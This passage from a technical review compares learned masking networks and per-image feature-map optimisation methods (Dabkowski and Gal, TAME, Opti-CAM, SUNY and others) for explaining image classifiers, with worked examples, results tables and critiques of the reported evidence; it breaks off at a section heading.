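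### Dabkowski and Gal's architecture

The masking network is a U-Net, a design in which one half shrinks the image into coarse feature maps and the other half enlarges them again, with links between the two halves at each resolution. It works as follows:

1. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet serves as the encoder and computes feature maps at five scales. Its weights stay frozen.
2. A feature filter takes the coarsest feature maps, which have 7 × 7 positions, and suppresses the positions that do not match the chosen class.
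3. Three upsampling blocks double the resolution in turn, to 14 × 14, 28 × 28 and 56 × 56. After each doubling, the block joins the result to the encoder's feature maps of the same size and processes them together.
4. A final layer outputs two channels, which the network combines into a 56 × 56 mask and enlarges to 224 × 224.

The feature filter computes

Y = X × σ(X · C)

at each position, where X is the list of 2,048 activations there, C is a list of learned numbers for the chosen class (its embedding), and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose there were only three activations, for whiskers, grass and water, and the embedding for "seal" were (3, −2, 0). A position with activations (2, 0, 1) has a dot product of 6, so the filter multiplies its activations by 0.998 and leaves them almost unchanged. A position with activations (0, 2, 1) has a dot product of −4, and the filter multiplies its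 activations by 0.018.

The network receives the class only at this step. The finer feature maps that arrive through the links are the same for every class, so the network has to use the coarse map to locate the object and uses the fine ones mainly to sharpen its outline. After training, similar breeds of dog have embeddings that are close together, and so do different kinds of fungus.

If C₀ and C₁ are the two output channels, the mask at each position is

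M = |C₀| / (|C₀| + |C₁|)

For example, values of 3 and −1 give a mask value of 0.75. Dabkowski and Gal found that the usual choice, a single channel with a sigmoid, did not train properly, and that the extra channel helped a great deal. One difference is that the ratio reaches exactly 0 or 1 when one of the channels is zero, whereas a sigmoid only approaches those values.

The encoder is a ResNet-50 even when the classifier under study is GoogLeNet or the older, weaker AlexNet. The classifier therefore affects the mask only through the training loss, and the masking network no longer needs it after training. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a smaller encoder from random weights on the small images of CIFAR-10, and a person could still recognise the objects in the resulting masks, so a pretrained encoder is not essential.

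### Why almost a third of the labels are false

An ImageNet training photograph normally comes with one label, for its main object. Dabkowski and Gal report that when the masking network always received that label, it learned to ignore the label and mask the main object every time. They therefore give it a false label in 30% of cases, and in those cases apply only the area penalty. An empty mask then gives the lowest possible loss, and the network can determine when to produce one only by comparing the label with the image.

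After this training, the network returned no mask for "Irish setter" in a photograph without one, and its mask for "desk" left out the cat. For "ski" it kept the skis and some of their surroundings, possibly because the classifier needs the surroundings. However, the penalty for a false label does not involve the classifier. If the classifier wrongly predicts an Irish setter, the training still favours an empty mask for that class, although the user may want to know what caused the mistake.

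### Speed and localisation

The masking network processes more than 100 images per second on a standard graphics card. To measure the localisation error, Dabkowski and Gal drew the smallest box containing all mask values above 0.5 and compared it with hand-drawn boxes around the object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

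| Method, with GoogLeNet as the classifier | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Box in the centre covering half the image | 46.3% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search for each image | 43.1% |
| Gradient | 41.7% |
| Cao and colleagues' gates | 38.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 36.9% |

The error was 36.7% with ResNet-50 as the classifier and 39.8% with AlexNet. A network trained on hand-drawn boxes did only slightly better, at 34.3%.

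The 6-point lead over Fong and Vedaldi does not isolate the benefit of training a network. Their search optimises deletion but not sufficiency, and it does not use a ResNet-50's feature maps. The test also rewards boxes around whole objects, even if the classifier used only part of the object.

### Training against a changing classifier

In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) try to find all the evidence that any classifier could use. They imagine a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A mask for either classifier would cover only the half that classifier uses. To cover both halves, the masking network has to train against more than one classifier.

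The masking network of Żołna and colleagues does not receive a label. Its loss has only two terms, which reward high entropy in the prediction on the masked-out image and a small mask. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Suppose that masking an image of a seal leaves probabilities of 0.02 for "seal", 0.95 for "otter" and 0.03 for "beach ball". This meets a deletion objective, because the probability of "seal" is now low. But the entropy is only 0.23, out of a possible 1.10, so the entropy objective still favors changing the mask until the remaining image supports no class. Żołna and colleagues chose entropy because masks that only lowered the probability of the correct class could turn one breed of dog into another.

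Training repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the classifier slightly so that it does better on both the original images and the masked-out ones.
2. At regular intervals, add a copy of the classifier to a pool of up to 30.
3. Pick the current classifier with a probability of one half, and otherwise a random one from the pool.
4. Adjust the masking network slightly to improve its loss against that classifier.

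The first step trains the classifier to use evidence that the mask has missed. If the mask covers only the left copy, the classifier learns to use the one on the right, and the mask then has to cover that too.

The masking network is simpler than Dabkowski and Gal's. It shares its encoder with the current classifier, resizes the feature maps from several depths to 56 × 56, stacks them and applies one more layer of filters. Using a separate encoder raised the localisation error from 36.1% to 46.8%.

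| Classifiers used to train the masking network | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| The original one only | 53.5% |
| The original and the latest | 41.3% |
| The latest only | 36.5% |
| A pool with a new copy every 1,000 steps | 36.2% |
| A pool with a new copy every 100 steps | 36.1% |

Almost all the improvement comes from letting the classifier change. The pool adds only 0.4 points, and ten runs of the final method ranged from 36.0% to 36.3%.

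The network trained against the original classifier did worse than a box in the centre of the image, and Żołna and colleagues show that artifacts were a large part of the reason. Its masks stopped most of the 37 other classifiers they tried from recognising the masked-out images. But accuracy rose dramatically when a simple algorithm filled the holes from nearby pixels, which means that much of the evidence was still in the image. Filling the holes did not help with masks from the network trained against the changing classifier. A masking network can therefore learn a general way of producing artifacts. However, this baseline had no smoothness penalty, sufficiency objective or random fills. Dabkowski and Gal used all three with a fixed classifier and reached 36.7%.

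Because the masking network does not need a label, it also works on classes that neither it nor the classifier was trained on. After training on half of ImageNet's classes, it had a localisation error of 39% to 40% on those classes and 40% to 43% on the others.

A map of this kind shows where the usable evidence is in the image, rather than explaining one given classifier. In the example with two copies, it would cover both halves even if the user's classifier ignored the right half. Żołna and colleagues suggest using such maps in medical imaging, because a doctor may want to see every sign of disease, not only those that one classifier relied on.

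### Which parts of the method matter

By 2020, masking networks differed in their objectives, fills, architectures and treatment of the classifier, and it was hard to tell which choices helped. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) varied one choice at a time. They used ResNet-50 as the classifier and a small masking network with two layers of filters, which took the classifier's feature maps as input but no label. They compared using a fixed classifier with using a changing pool of co-trained classifiers, as Żołna and colleagues had done.

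#### Objectives

The first experiment compared three objectives for the masking network: raising the class probability on the masked-in image, lowering it on the masked-out image, and raising the entropy on the masked-out image. All three were combined with penalties for the mask's size and roughness, but the size penalty took effect for an image only once the mask had met its objective, for instance once the classifier recognised the masked-in image.

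The table gives the localisation error, where lower is better, and the pixel average precision, where higher is better. Pixel average precision compares the mask with a hand-drawn outline pixel by pixel, at every possible threshold. Phang and colleagues computed the localisation errors on 50,000 images held out from the training set.

| Objective | Error, fixed | Error, co-trained | Precision, fixed | Precision, co-trained |
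|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise masked-in probability | 39.8 | 40.3 | 55.8 | 47.7 |
| Lower masked-out probability | 41.2 | 34.0 | 64.2 | 55.2 |
| Raise masked-out entropy | 39.7 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 51.7 |
| Raise masked-in and lower masked-out probability | 38.0 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 60.9 |
| Raise masked-in probability and masked-out entropy | 35.7 | 33.4 | 57.3 | 60.2 |

Combining the masked-in objective with entropy gives the lowest localisation error with both fixed and co-trained classifiers. The error is 4.0 points lower than with the best single objective when the classifier is fixed, but only 0.6 points lower when it is co-trained. Using both objectives therefore helps more when the mask is meant to explain a particular classifier.

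Co-training improves the two masked-out objectives by 5 to 7 points but does not improve the masked-in one. This fits how co-training works, because as the classifier learns to use the evidence a mask leaves behind, the mask has to remove more. The masked-in objective only requires the mask to keep enough evidence, so co-training doesn't put the same pressure on it.

Phang and colleagues write that both masked-out objectives perform extremely poorly with a fixed classifier, but in their table the localisation errors of these objectives are close to that of the masked-in objective. Lowering the masked-out probability alone also gives the highest pixel average precision of all the variants in the study. Either that precision figure is wrong or the case for combining objectives depends on the measure used.

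#### Layers

Phang and colleagues then trained separate masking networks that used feature maps from only some of the classifier's layers. Layer 1 has the finest feature maps, at 56 × 56, and layer 5 the coarsest, at 7 × 7. The table shows localisation errors with the best pair of objectives.

| Layers read | Fixed classifier | Co-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 65.1 |
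| 3 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 35.1 |
| 5 | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| All five | 35.7 | 33.4 |

Layers 4 and 5 carry nearly all the information that the masking network can use. A network that uses only these two layers does slightly better than one that uses all five when the classifier is co-trained, and slightly worse when the classifier is fixed. Its pixel average precision is about one point higher in both cases. With layer 1 or 2 alone and a co-trained classifier, training failed and the masks were almost empty.

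The fine layers contain all the information in layers 4 and 5, since the network computes those layers from them. But a masking network with only two layers of its own cannot turn edges and textures into objects, so it needs feature maps in which the classifier has already done so. More surprisingly, adding the fine layers to the coarser ones hardly helps. Localisation error is a coarse measure of any benefit, because a box needs only a rough outline, but pixel average precision should improve with sharper edges, and it did not improve either.

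#### Fills

By default, removed pixels simply became zero. Phang and colleagues also tried blur and two generative models, CA-GAN and DFNet, with the masking network reading layers 4 and 5:

| Fill | Fixed classifier | Co-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Blur | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| CA-GAN | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| DFNet | 39.6 | 38.7 |

Neither blur nor generated content reduced the localisation error. Using CA-GAN and forcing each mask value to be exactly 0 or 1 increased it further, to 42.9 and 38.1. Most of the ordinary masks were already nearly binary, so forcing binary values could not have helped much.

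A co-trained classifier may not need a realistic fill because it has learned to deal with holes, but this does not explain why generated content did the most harm with the fixed classifier. Chang and colleagues' results suggest another reason. Their masks with CA-GAN were the most compact and had the worst localisation error. DFNet likewise improved the saliency metric here, which rewards small crops that keep the prediction. Phang and colleagues chose the best variant at each stage by localisation error, which favours masks that cover whole objects.

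#### Final results and training with few examples

On ImageNet's official validation images, the final co-trained version had a localisation error of 35.8%, and the fixed version had 39.7%. Żołna and colleagues got 36.1%, only 0.3 percentage points above the co-trained version, so the extra objective and other changes reduced the error only slightly. The fixed version did worse than Dabkowski and Gal's network, which had the advantage of receiving the correct label.

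The masking network can be trained with few examples. With ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, the co-trained version reached 38.5%, which was 0.7 points worse than using every image for the same number of training steps and 2.7 points worse than full training. Using 125 images from each of 100 classes gave a worse result despite providing 12,500 images instead of 10,000, so the variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. The classifier had already learned from over a million photographs, so the masking network probably only has to learn how to extract an object's position from feature maps that already contain it.

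#### Sanity checks

Phang and colleagues also ran three tests of whether the masks depend on what the classifier has learned:

- They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell steeply, and more so with masks from the co-trained version.
- They replaced the classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer. The masks became less and less similar to the originals.
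- They trained a classifier on randomly shuffled labels. Its masks had little in common with those for the normal classifier, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.13.

Both versions passed all three tests. Passing the first test shows that the removed pixels are useful for recognising the object, but the test uses new classifiers, not the one the mask is meant to explain. The second test is easy to pass for a masking network that reads the classifier's feature maps, because randomising the classifier's weights scrambles the masking network's input.

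### One mask for each class

Dabkowski and Gal's network has to run again for each class, and Phang and colleagues' network cannot distinguish between classes. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains a network that outputs a separate mask for every class in one pass. The network is a DeepLabV3, an architecture designed to label every pixel, and is trained from scratch. It takes only the image as input, not the classifier's feature maps. The classifier is frozen and used only to compute the loss.

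The method is made for photographs with several labels. During training, it merges the masks for all the correct labels into a target mask by taking the highest value at each pixel, and it merges the other masks into a non-target mask. The loss then has four parts:

- On the image masked in with the target mask, the classifier should find all the correct labels and no others.
- On the masked-out image, its output should have high entropy.
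- Both merged masks should be small, and each correct class's own mask should stay within a minimum and a maximum area.
- Both merged masks should be smooth.

Penalising the non-target mask does the same job as Dabkowski and Gal's false labels, but for all the wrong classes at once.

The area limits replace the fixed area in Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations with a range. Suppose a mask has four values, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and must cover between a quarter and a half of the image. The highest value should be 1, so it adds a penalty of 0.1. The two lowest should be 0, so they add 0.2 and 0.1. The second value, 0.6, lies between the limits and adds no penalty. The average penalty is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. Because the area can vary, a small bottle and a large bus can have masks of different sizes without a separate search for each area.

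Stalder and colleagues used photographs containing cats to test whether the masks are specific to their class. They kept only what each mask covered and recorded the probability that the classifier VGG-16 assigned to "cat". They compared their network with Grad-CAM and with a version of their network trained on Dabkowski and Gal's loss.

| Part of the image kept | Stalder and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Dabkowski and Gal's loss |
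|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Mask for "cat" | 60.6% | 43.7% | 72.6% |
| Mask for "dog" | 6.3% | 9.0% | 59.2% |

Random guessing among 20 classes would give 5%, so the mask for "dog" removed nearly all the evidence for a cat. The last column is weak evidence about Dabkowski and Gal's original method, because the adapted version lacks the embedding and feature filter that the original uses to select the class.

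Stalder and colleagues also compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines. On PASCAL VOC with VGG-16, 74.6% of the mask agreed with the outline, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM and 66.3% for an empty mask. On COCO, whose photographs are more crowded, the network scored 69.9% with VGG-16 and 65.3% with ResNet-50, both below the 70.4% for an empty mask. They acknowledge that ResNet-50 was harder to explain on COCO, and note that a good mask need not match the outline. For example, their masks for "train" included the tracks, as did those of every other method they tried.

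Stalder and colleagues trained their network on PASCAL VOC for up to 12 hours. It then explained VGG-16's predictions on 210 images in 8 seconds, while iGOS++ took nearly 3 hours and extremal perturbations took almost 6. At these rates, the network takes less total time, including training, than extremal perturbations after about 420 images and less than iGOS++ after about 850. For a handful of images, a separate search for each is faster.

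The method uses the dataset's labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Stalder and colleagues argue that this helps with objects the classifier missed, but they assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on the training images. If it often predicts objects that are absent, the penalty on the non-target mask discourages the mask network from marking the regions that led to those predictions.

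### The TAME family

Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2023), in *TAME*, return to the classifier's own feature maps and train on its own predictions. Whatever label the classifier gives an image, right or wrong, is the label that the mask has to preserve. For ResNet-50 the method reads the last three stages, in two steps:

1. Each stage has its own feature branch, which mixes the feature maps at every position, adds the originals back, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to 28 × 28.
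2. A fusion branch stacks the 3,584 resulting maps and computes a weighted sum of them for each of the 1,000 classes. A sigmoid turns every sum into a mask.

Each mask is therefore similar to a class activation map, but it draws on three layers and learns its weights from masked images.

The loss rewards a high class probability on the masked-in image and penalises the mask's area and roughness, but it has no deletion objective. The area penalty raises each mask value to the power 0.3 before summing, so a value of 0.01 adds a quarter as much to the penalty as a value of 1. This heavily penalises low mask values spread across the whole image and pushes the mask towards zero at unimportant positions.

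After training, Ntrougkas and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a rescaling that sets the lowest value in each map to 0 and the highest to 1. The map that a user sees is therefore not exactly the mask used to compute the loss during training.

They also varied the number of layers. The table shows the average drop in the class probability (lower is better), as a percentage of its original value, when the classifier receives the image masked by the whole map or by only the 15% of its pixels with the highest values.

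| Layers read | VGG-16, whole map | VGG-16, top 15% | ResNet-50, whole map | ResNet-50, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12.1 | 74.2 | 11.3 | 79.6 |
| Two | 10.7 | 71.9 | 9.5 | 78.0 |
| Three | 9.3 | 73.3 | 7.8 | 78.6 |

Adding a second layer improves results on every measure. Adding a third helps only when the whole map is used and slightly hurts when only the top pixels remain, which agrees with Phang and colleagues' finding that the last two layers are nearly enough.

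The maps can help explain mistakes. VGG-16 labelled a lighthouse "sundial", and the map for that label concentrated on the roof, which looks a little like a sundial. In a photograph of a spoonbill, the maps for "spoonbill" emphasised the bird's bill, while those for "flamingo" did not.

*T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) extends the method to vision transformers. Because a transformer's layers output a list of vectors instead of a stack of grids, *T-TAME* adds an adapter between the classifier and the feature branches. For a photograph of a Siamese cat, the resulting map showed that ViT-B/16 relied mainly on the head.

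#### Borrowed feature maps

TAME and T-TAME need access to the classifier's layers, and each new architecture may require changes. *P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) instead uses the feature maps of a separate, frozen ResNet-18, much as Dabkowski and Gal used a ResNet-50 to explain AlexNet and GoogLeNet. It keeps the branches and the three kinds of loss term, but also applies the area and roughness penalties to the maps for a random sample of other classes. The feature maps come from four stages of ResNet-18, so the masks have 56 × 56 positions.

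For ViT-B/16, the borrowed feature maps were better than the transformer's own at identifying pixels that preserve the prediction. When only the top 15% of pixels remained, the average drop was 62.7% with P-TAME and 72.9% with T-TAME. But removing P-TAME's highest-ranked pixels destroyed the prediction less effectively. Over a range of removal levels, the classifier still predicted the original label in 33.9% of cases, compared with 24.7% for T-TAME. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute such mixed results mainly to resolution, since ranking 3,136 positions correctly is harder than ranking 196. For ResNet-50, the two methods were close on both tests.

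Ntrougkas and colleagues also add up the fusion weights for each stage of ResNet-18, get shares of 6.7%, 13.4%, 26.7% and 53.2%, and conclude that deeper stages contribute more. But the four stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 feature maps, which are 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3% of the total. The shares are nearly proportional to the number of feature maps, so they are not evidence that a feature map from a deep stage matters more than one from an early stage.

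A randomisation test raises a similar problem. The masks for ResNet-50 changed sharply when its weights were randomised. But P-TAME's trained branches take input only from the image and ResNet-18, so unless they are retrained, randomising the classifier can affect the result only by changing which class's mask the method selects. The test is informative only if the branches are trained again for each randomised classifier.

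### Training the classifier and the masking network together

*P-TAME* and its predecessors leave the classifier alone. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, build the mask into the classifier instead. A U-Net looks at the image and produces one mask, with no label to guide it. Noise with the same average and spread as the image's pixels fills the removed region. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked-in image and the original, and the two networks train together on five losses with equal weights:

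- the classification error on the masked-in image
- the classification error on the original image
- the difference between ResNet-18's internal descriptions of the two images
- the roughness of the mask
- the distance between the distribution of mask values and a target distribution

The last term takes the place of an area penalty and discourages the network from dimming the whole image evenly. The target is a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, which puts most values near 0 or 1 and has an average of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The masks on ImageNet had an average of about 0.5, so they kept considerably more of the image than the target implies.

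| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New classifier, original image | New classifier, masked-in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| Brain scans | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet objects on new backgrounds | 57.2% | 57.3% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on masked-in images is about 2 points below an ordinary ResNet-18's on ImageNet and 8 points below on CIFAR-100, where the images are only 32 pixels wide. When Formby and colleagues pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds, masking raised accuracy by almost 3 points, which suggests that the masks removed some misleading background. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, all versions scored about 2%.

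The final prediction for the masked-in image depends only on what the mask and the noise leave visible, so the visible region is sufficient by construction. Formby and colleagues caution that the masks do not show everything that contributes to a prediction. If the predictions for the masked-in and original images differ, something outside the mask must have mattered. Because the U-Net takes the whole image as input, the mask's shape might itself encode the answer. In ultrasound scans, the black border already satisfied much of the sparsity target, so the masks often kept the whole central area.

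### How the designs differ

The table compares what each masking network reads, what its training rewards or penalises, and what happens to the classifier.

| Method | Layers read | Objectives | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | Four scales of a ResNet-50 | Sufficiency, deletion, area, smoothness | Frozen |
| Żołna and colleagues | Several layers of the classifier | Masked-out entropy, area | Changing pool |
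| Phang and colleagues | Layers 4 and 5 of the classifier | Sufficiency, masked-out entropy, area, smoothness | Frozen or changing pool |
| Stalder and colleagues | None, only the image | Sufficiency, masked-out entropy, area limits, smoothness | Frozen |
| TAME and T-TAME | Typically three layers of the classifier | Sufficiency, area, smoothness | Frozen |
| P-TAME | Four layers of a separate ResNet-18 | Sufficiency, area, smoothness | Frozen |
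| Formby and colleagues | None, only the image | Sufficiency, accuracy on the original, consistency, sparsity, smoothness | Trained with the masking network |

Training the classifier jointly with the mask can make the mask larger or smaller, depending on which images the classifier is trained on. Żołna and colleagues use masked-out images, so the classifier learns to use whatever the mask has missed, and the mask has to grow to cover that too. The mask can shrink when Formby and colleagues train on masked-in images, because the classifier learns to manage with whatever the mask keeps. In a photograph of two seals, the first method should cover both, while the second can keep just one, though it may keep more if the sparsity target allows a larger mask.

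The TAME family shares that second tendency, although its classifier is frozen, because no term in its loss penalises leaving a seal outside the mask. Phang and colleagues reduced localisation error by 4 points when they added a masked-out objective with a fixed classifier, which suggests that omitting one could worsen localisation. The ablations in *TAME* vary the branches and the number of layers but not the objectives, so they do not test whether a deletion term would improve its maps.

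## Masks and weights optimised on the feature maps themselves

A masking network learns from many photographs how to turn feature maps into a mask. It is also possible to search for the best use of the feature maps one image at a time, as Fong and Vedaldi did with pixels. Methods of this kind adjust one of three things, and "keep" and "remove" mean something different for each:

| What the method adjusts | Keep | Remove |
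|---|---|---|
| Weights that combine feature maps into one image mask | Leave pixels with high mask values as they are | Darken pixels with low mask values |
| A mask over channels | Leave a whole feature map unchanged | Set the feature map to zero at every position |
| A mask over positions in a layer | Pass on the activations at that position | Replace them with noise or zeros |

Only the weights lead to an edited image. With the other two, the classifier receives the intact image and the edit is made partway through the network. The result therefore describes feature maps, and drawing conclusions about pixels takes a further step.

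### Choosing the weights for each image

Class activation methods differ in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of the class score over each feature map. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, find the weights by optimisation instead. Their map is

S(u) = Σ_k softmax(u)_k × A_k

where A_k is the k-th feature map of a chosen layer and u contains one adjustable number for each feature map. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Opti-CAM enlarges S(u) to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. It then adjusts u to raise the class score on this masked-in image.

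Suppose a layer has three feature maps and four positions, which lie over a seal's face, its body, the water and the sky. The first map responds to whiskers, with activations of (4, 0, 0, 0). The second responds to fur, with (2, 4, 0, 0), and the third to water, with (0, 0, 4, 2). Different values of u then give these masks:

| u | Weights | Face | Body | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
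| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

No choice of u gives a mask over the body alone, because the only feature map active there is also active at the face. The optimiser can produce only patterns that the classifier's feature maps can form, which is probably why Opti-CAM works without a smoothness penalty.

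The objective has no deletion term or area term. In a photograph of two seals where either seal is enough for the prediction, a mask over one seal, a mask over both, and a mask that also kept harmless background would all do about equally well. The results on ImageNet with ResNet-50 fit this description. In the table, Fake-CAM is a deliberately uninformative map that keeps almost the whole image. Average drop and average gain measure how much the class probability falls or rises when only the region kept by the mask is shown. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in order of saliency.

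| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average gain (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | 38.1 | 9.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM easily scores best on gain, a metric close to what it optimises, but does worse than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion. Zhang and colleagues respond that these two metrics favour small, compact maps. That is true, but a map that ranks the evidence poorly would also score badly on them.

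Zhang and colleagues also tested hand-drawn boxes around the objects, using VGG16. Keeping only the box lowered the class probability by 67% on average, while keeping only what lay outside the box lowered it by 44%. Opti-CAM's own masks lowered it by 1.4% when complete, 63% when cut down to the part inside the box and 35% when cut down to the part outside. The researchers conclude that a map that explains the classifier need not locate the object. The background clearly carried a lot of evidence, although cutting out a box against a blank fill also adds hard edges, which can themselves distort predictions.

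### Formulas for the weights

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) introduced SISE, which takes feature maps from the ends of several blocks, whereas Opti-CAM uses a single layer. SISE uses gradients to select feature maps in each block, applies each one to the image as a mask, and weights it by how confident the classifier remains. It then fuses the blocks' maps into one, so that the finer early maps can add detail to the coarse late ones. SISE computes the weights with a fixed rule instead of optimising them.

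Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, search for the rule itself. Their program, SyCAM, starts from a few ingredients for a feature map's weight:

- its average gradient, as in Grad-CAM, or the same gradients with all but the largest 5, 10, 20 or 50 set to zero
- the class score on the image masked by that feature map, as in a method called Score-CAM
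- the relative fall in the class score when that feature map becomes zero, as in Ablation-CAM

SyCAM combines these by addition, multiplication and setting negative values to zero, and scores each new formula on a metric that the user chooses. To save time, it discards a formula that scores the same as an earlier one on 10 test images. It tests the others on 100 images, then on 1,000, then on the full set, and stops testing a formula as soon as it scores worse than the best so far. Three rounds of combination produce about 1,000 formulas, and a fourth would produce over a million, so most searches ended at a 24-hour limit.

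In 12 searches on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with three networks and variants of the insertion and deletion scores, SyCAM's best formula never beat the best existing method by more than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In several cases the search returned Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM itself. The scores also come from the same images used in the search, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

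For VGG-16 and VGG-19, every winning formula on deletion included the Ablation-CAM ingredient, while every winning formula on insertion included the Score-CAM ingredient and left out the Ablation-CAM one, so no single formula was best on both tests. This makes sense because Ablation-CAM tests the effect of removing a feature map, and Score-CAM tests what the map's region can do alone.

SyCAM can also optimise agreement with an expert. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, it raised the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lay inside doctors' outlines from 0.188 to 0.197. But Luque-Cerpa and colleagues note that such a metric assumes the classifier relies on the outlined area. If the classifier relied on characters printed at the edge of the X-ray, a formula chosen this way would tend to hide this.

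### Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency

The split between the two ingredients suggests giving each feature map two scores. Xuan, Deng and colleagues, in *SUNY*, define them for any set F of feature maps. If p is the class probability for the full image, then

- the necessity of F is (p − probability after removing F) / p
- the sufficiency of F is (probability when keeping only F) / p

SUNY enlarges a feature map into a mask, then multiplies the image by the mask to keep the feature map, or by 1 minus the mask to remove it. It selects the feature maps that individually score highest on necessity and, separately, those that score highest on sufficiency. Within each selection, it divides credit among the maps using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A map's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the maps are added one at a time, over all possible orders.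 SUNY uses the two sets of values as weights for two sums of feature maps, which it draws as one heatmap with a two-dimensional colour scale.

The averaging can erase the difference that the two scores are meant to show. Suppose one feature map exactly covers seal A and another exactly covers seal B. The table gives the scores for A's feature map.

| Classifier | Necessity alone | Sufficiency alone | Shapley value, necessity | Shapley value, sufficiency |
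|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Needs both | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The individual scores differ between the two classifiers, but the Shapley values are all the same. If both scores cover all the feature maps, and removing some of them has the same effect as keeping only the rest, then what a feature map adds to the sufficiency of one group equals what it adds to the necessity of a complementary group. Shapley values weight these two contributions equally, so the averages must agree. SUNY's two maps can differ only because it selects different feature maps for each, and because overlapping masks do not divide an image cleanly into kept and removed parts.

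In practice, the sufficient and necessary regions differ. In a photograph of a gull, the head was sufficient and the lower wing was necessary. For two species of kingfisher, the sufficiency maps covered the head and neck, which look alike in both species, while the necessity maps covered the belly, which distinguishes them. One misclassified bird had a clearly visible red belly, as does the species the classifier predicted.

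Xuan and colleagues also tested each half of the method alone. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.180 | 0.689 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.693 |
| SUNY, necessity only | 0.137 | 0.655 |
| SUNY, sufficiency only | 0.222 | 0.692 |
| SUNY, both | 0.132 | 0.699 |

Necessity alone does well on deletion and badly on insertion, and sufficiency alone does the reverse. Combining them does no worse on either test than the better single objective, which supports using both. The combination beats RISE only slightly, and only on insertion. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability it preserves.

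### Masks over channels

SUNY tests feature maps by editing pixels, whereas Fong and colleagues mask the feature maps directly. They used a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels and 14 × 14 positions, and multiplied each channel's feature map by a single mask value, the same at every position. The rest of the network then computes the class score from the masked feature maps.

The search is the same as for their extremal perturbations, except that it varies the number of channels instead of the area. It tries 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528, and the threshold is again the original class score. There is no smoothness constraint, because channels have no neighbours. Each search takes 300 steps, and the penalty that enforces the size grows during the first 150.

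A photograph of a Leonberg, a large breed of dog, needed 25 channels. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (2019), 17 of 40 photographs needed only one channel, and a photograph of a fireboat needed the most, 100. These counts don't show that GoogLeNet recognises a banana or a cougar with one channel. The test uses the raw class score, so another class could score higher, and the threshold is easy to reach when the classifier gave the class a low score to begin with. The later layers also never received an input with 527 silent channels during training.

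A list of channels is hard for a person to interpret, so Fong and colleagues use feature inversion. They generate an image whose activations match the masked ones as closely as possible, and compare it with an image generated from the unmasked activations. Whatever appears only in the unmasked image came from channels that the class score did not need. They also average the masks over all the validation images of a class to find its most important channel. This was channel 466 for chickadees and channel 124 for African elephants, and the images generated for these channels look specific to those animals. However, Fong and colleagues show only selected pictures and do not measure how often the top channel is this specific.

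### Noise at each position

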